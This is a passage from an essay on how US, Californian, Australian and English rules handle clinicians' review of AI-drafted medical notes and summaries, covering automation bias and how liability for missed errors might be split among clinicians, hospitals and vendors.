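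The condition about independent review applies to the software, regardless of what the clinician does with it. The FDA recommends that vendors state what data the tool needs, explain in plain language how it works, and alert the clinician if expected data are missing. Such alerts could prevent some omissions. For instance, the chart-summary tool at UC San Diego Health received no radiology reports, and with a notice saying so, users would have known to open the reports themselves. The notice would not reveal a fact that the model received but left out. The guidance is not binding, places no duties on clinicians or hospitals, and doesn't cover the order of writing and reading.

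Software for urgent decisions, such as detecting a stroke, can't meet the fourth condition because, the FDA reasons, automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. A routine discharge probably isn't time-critical, but a resident with six patients to discharge by the evening is also short of time, and the FDA assumes in its examples of acceptable tools that the clinician has enough.

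### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030 has applied to messages to patients since January 1, 2025 (BCLP, *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*). A clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message (California Legislature, *California AB 3030*, 2024). According to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024), the review must happen before the message is sent, and the law doesn't cover scheduling or billing. These duties fall on the clinic or hospital rather than the vendor, and the clinician may write before or after reading the draft.

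A clinician who reads a draft, misses a serious error and sends it still qualifies for the exemption from California's disclaimer requirement. If the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues had been writing to real patients in California, the faulty replies they read and sent would not have needed a disclaimer. The patients would not have been told that AI wrote the replies, so they would have had less reason to question them.

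But there is a good argument for the exemption. If a clinic had to add the disclaimer even to messages a clinician had read, it would have less incentive to pay for that review.

### Guidance on scribes in Australia and England

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) makes clinicians accountable for every AI output that informs a decision or enters the record. They must confirm that each document is accurate and complete, ideally during or at the end of the visit. The Commission's companion document on ambient scribes, *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), recommends that clinicians check for hallucinations, missing information and excessive summarising. They should also label records that AI helped to write.

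Both documents address clinicians, so they present many of the organisation's duties as things for the clinician to confirm, such as whether the organisation has approved the tool and monitors its performance. The Victorian Department of Health's *Ambient AI scribes advisory* (2026) addresses employers directly and requires health services to update their privacy and record-keeping policies to fit the scribe they use. Vendors may have to register a scribe as a medical device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician never mentioned to the patient.

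Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, hospitals in England should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, train staff, audit the notes and ensure that users approve the output before anyone acts on it. The guidance lists automation bias among the risks to reduce, but offers little advice on how to do so beyond training and reminders to review. Suppliers that want to join a national registry must provide safety evidence, build in safeguards against misuse and register the product as a medical device in at least the lowest-risk class. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so each hospital has to make its own assessment.

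NHS England's separate page for staff, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the user "responsible and accountable" for accuracy. Users must check the notes every time, soon enough for a meaningful review, and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

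The page also suggests telling patients that the clinic will delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. After that, nobody can check the recording for anything the note left out.

The Australian and English guidance covers when to review a note but not whether to write something beforehand. A clinician who jots down three points as the patient leaves, then opens and checks the scribe's note, would comply with both. The Australian guide to clinical AI in general would apply to Pettit's summary, but the documents on scribes strictly wouldn't, because the model drafts the summary from her chart rather than from a recorded conversation.

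The same AI scribe can count as a medical device in one country and not in another. NHS England says a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation "likely would qualify as a medical device", whereas Australia's regulator generally doesn't treat scribes as devices. The clinician has to check the note in either case.

### Who answers for an error in a signed draft?

The Australian commission and NHS England both hold the clinician responsible for what goes into the record. Bala (2026), who analyses billing and workflow for medical practices, defends this view in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*. Bala argues that a scribe is only a drafting instrument, that the physician who signs remains the author, and that checking whether the words are true takes a physician rather than a proofreader. This is often right. For example, the resident may be the only person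 who knows that Pettit skips her tablets, and so the only one who could notice that the summary doesn't mention it.

Bala also cites a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% unedited. At that error rate, a physician who signs 20 notes a day would have the hard task of finding about one seriously wrong note among them. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes, so the 15% doesn't show how many errors got through.

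The public health researcher Stacy Carter and co-authors, in a commentary on Medical Xpress (2024), agree that doctors must check every summary but doubt that they always will. Busy clinicians might accept the text without checking it, and tired or inexperienced ones might assume that the AI is right and their own memory wrong. If these clinicians wrote a few lines before the draft appeared, they could compare it with those lines instead of relying on memory. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, objects more generally in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

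Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's division of responsibility between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems doesn't match the causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier can warn clinicians about over-reliance, but it doesn't decide how many patients they see. Training also didn't fully protect the physicians Qazi and colleagues tested from flawed advice.

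Both sides want clinicians to check drafts, and even Bala thinks practices must leave time for it and track how many notes are signed unedited. Responsibility is harder to assign when a clinician checks a draft and still misses an error. When most competent people miss the same error, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, blaming the clinician who signed will do little to prevent the next one. But if people share responsibility without settling who does what, everyone may leave the checking to someone else.

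It would make more sense to hold each party responsible for what it controls. Pettit's resident should answer for signing a draft without reading it, or for leaving out something they knew the GP needed. The hospital decides how much time the resident has and whether radiology reports reach the model. The vendor decides whether the screen shows which documents the model used, and should test how often the model's drafts omit follow-up.

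Courts have not settled how to divide liability. NHS England calls the question "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. If nobody can establish which party is liable, the claim may fall to the NHS trust that runs the hospital, because a trust can't delegate its duty of care to patients. Pettit might therefore have a claim against the trust even if the resident could not reasonably have noticed the omission. NHS England advises trusts to set out the supplier's share of the liability in the contract.

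The division of responsibility also affects whether a hospital would adopt a write-first rule. A hospital gains little from paying for the extra minutes clinicians spend writing if only the signer is responsible for errors. Sharing that responsibility would give it more reason to find out whether the extra time prevents omissions.

A saved entry could also be used against the resident. If the entry mentions the nodule and the signed summary doesn't, the entry shows that the resident knew about the nodule and left it out. Residents who fear this would probably write as little as the software allows. A hospital that saves these entries should decide beforehand who may read them and for what purpose, though it may not be able to keep them out of a lawsuit.
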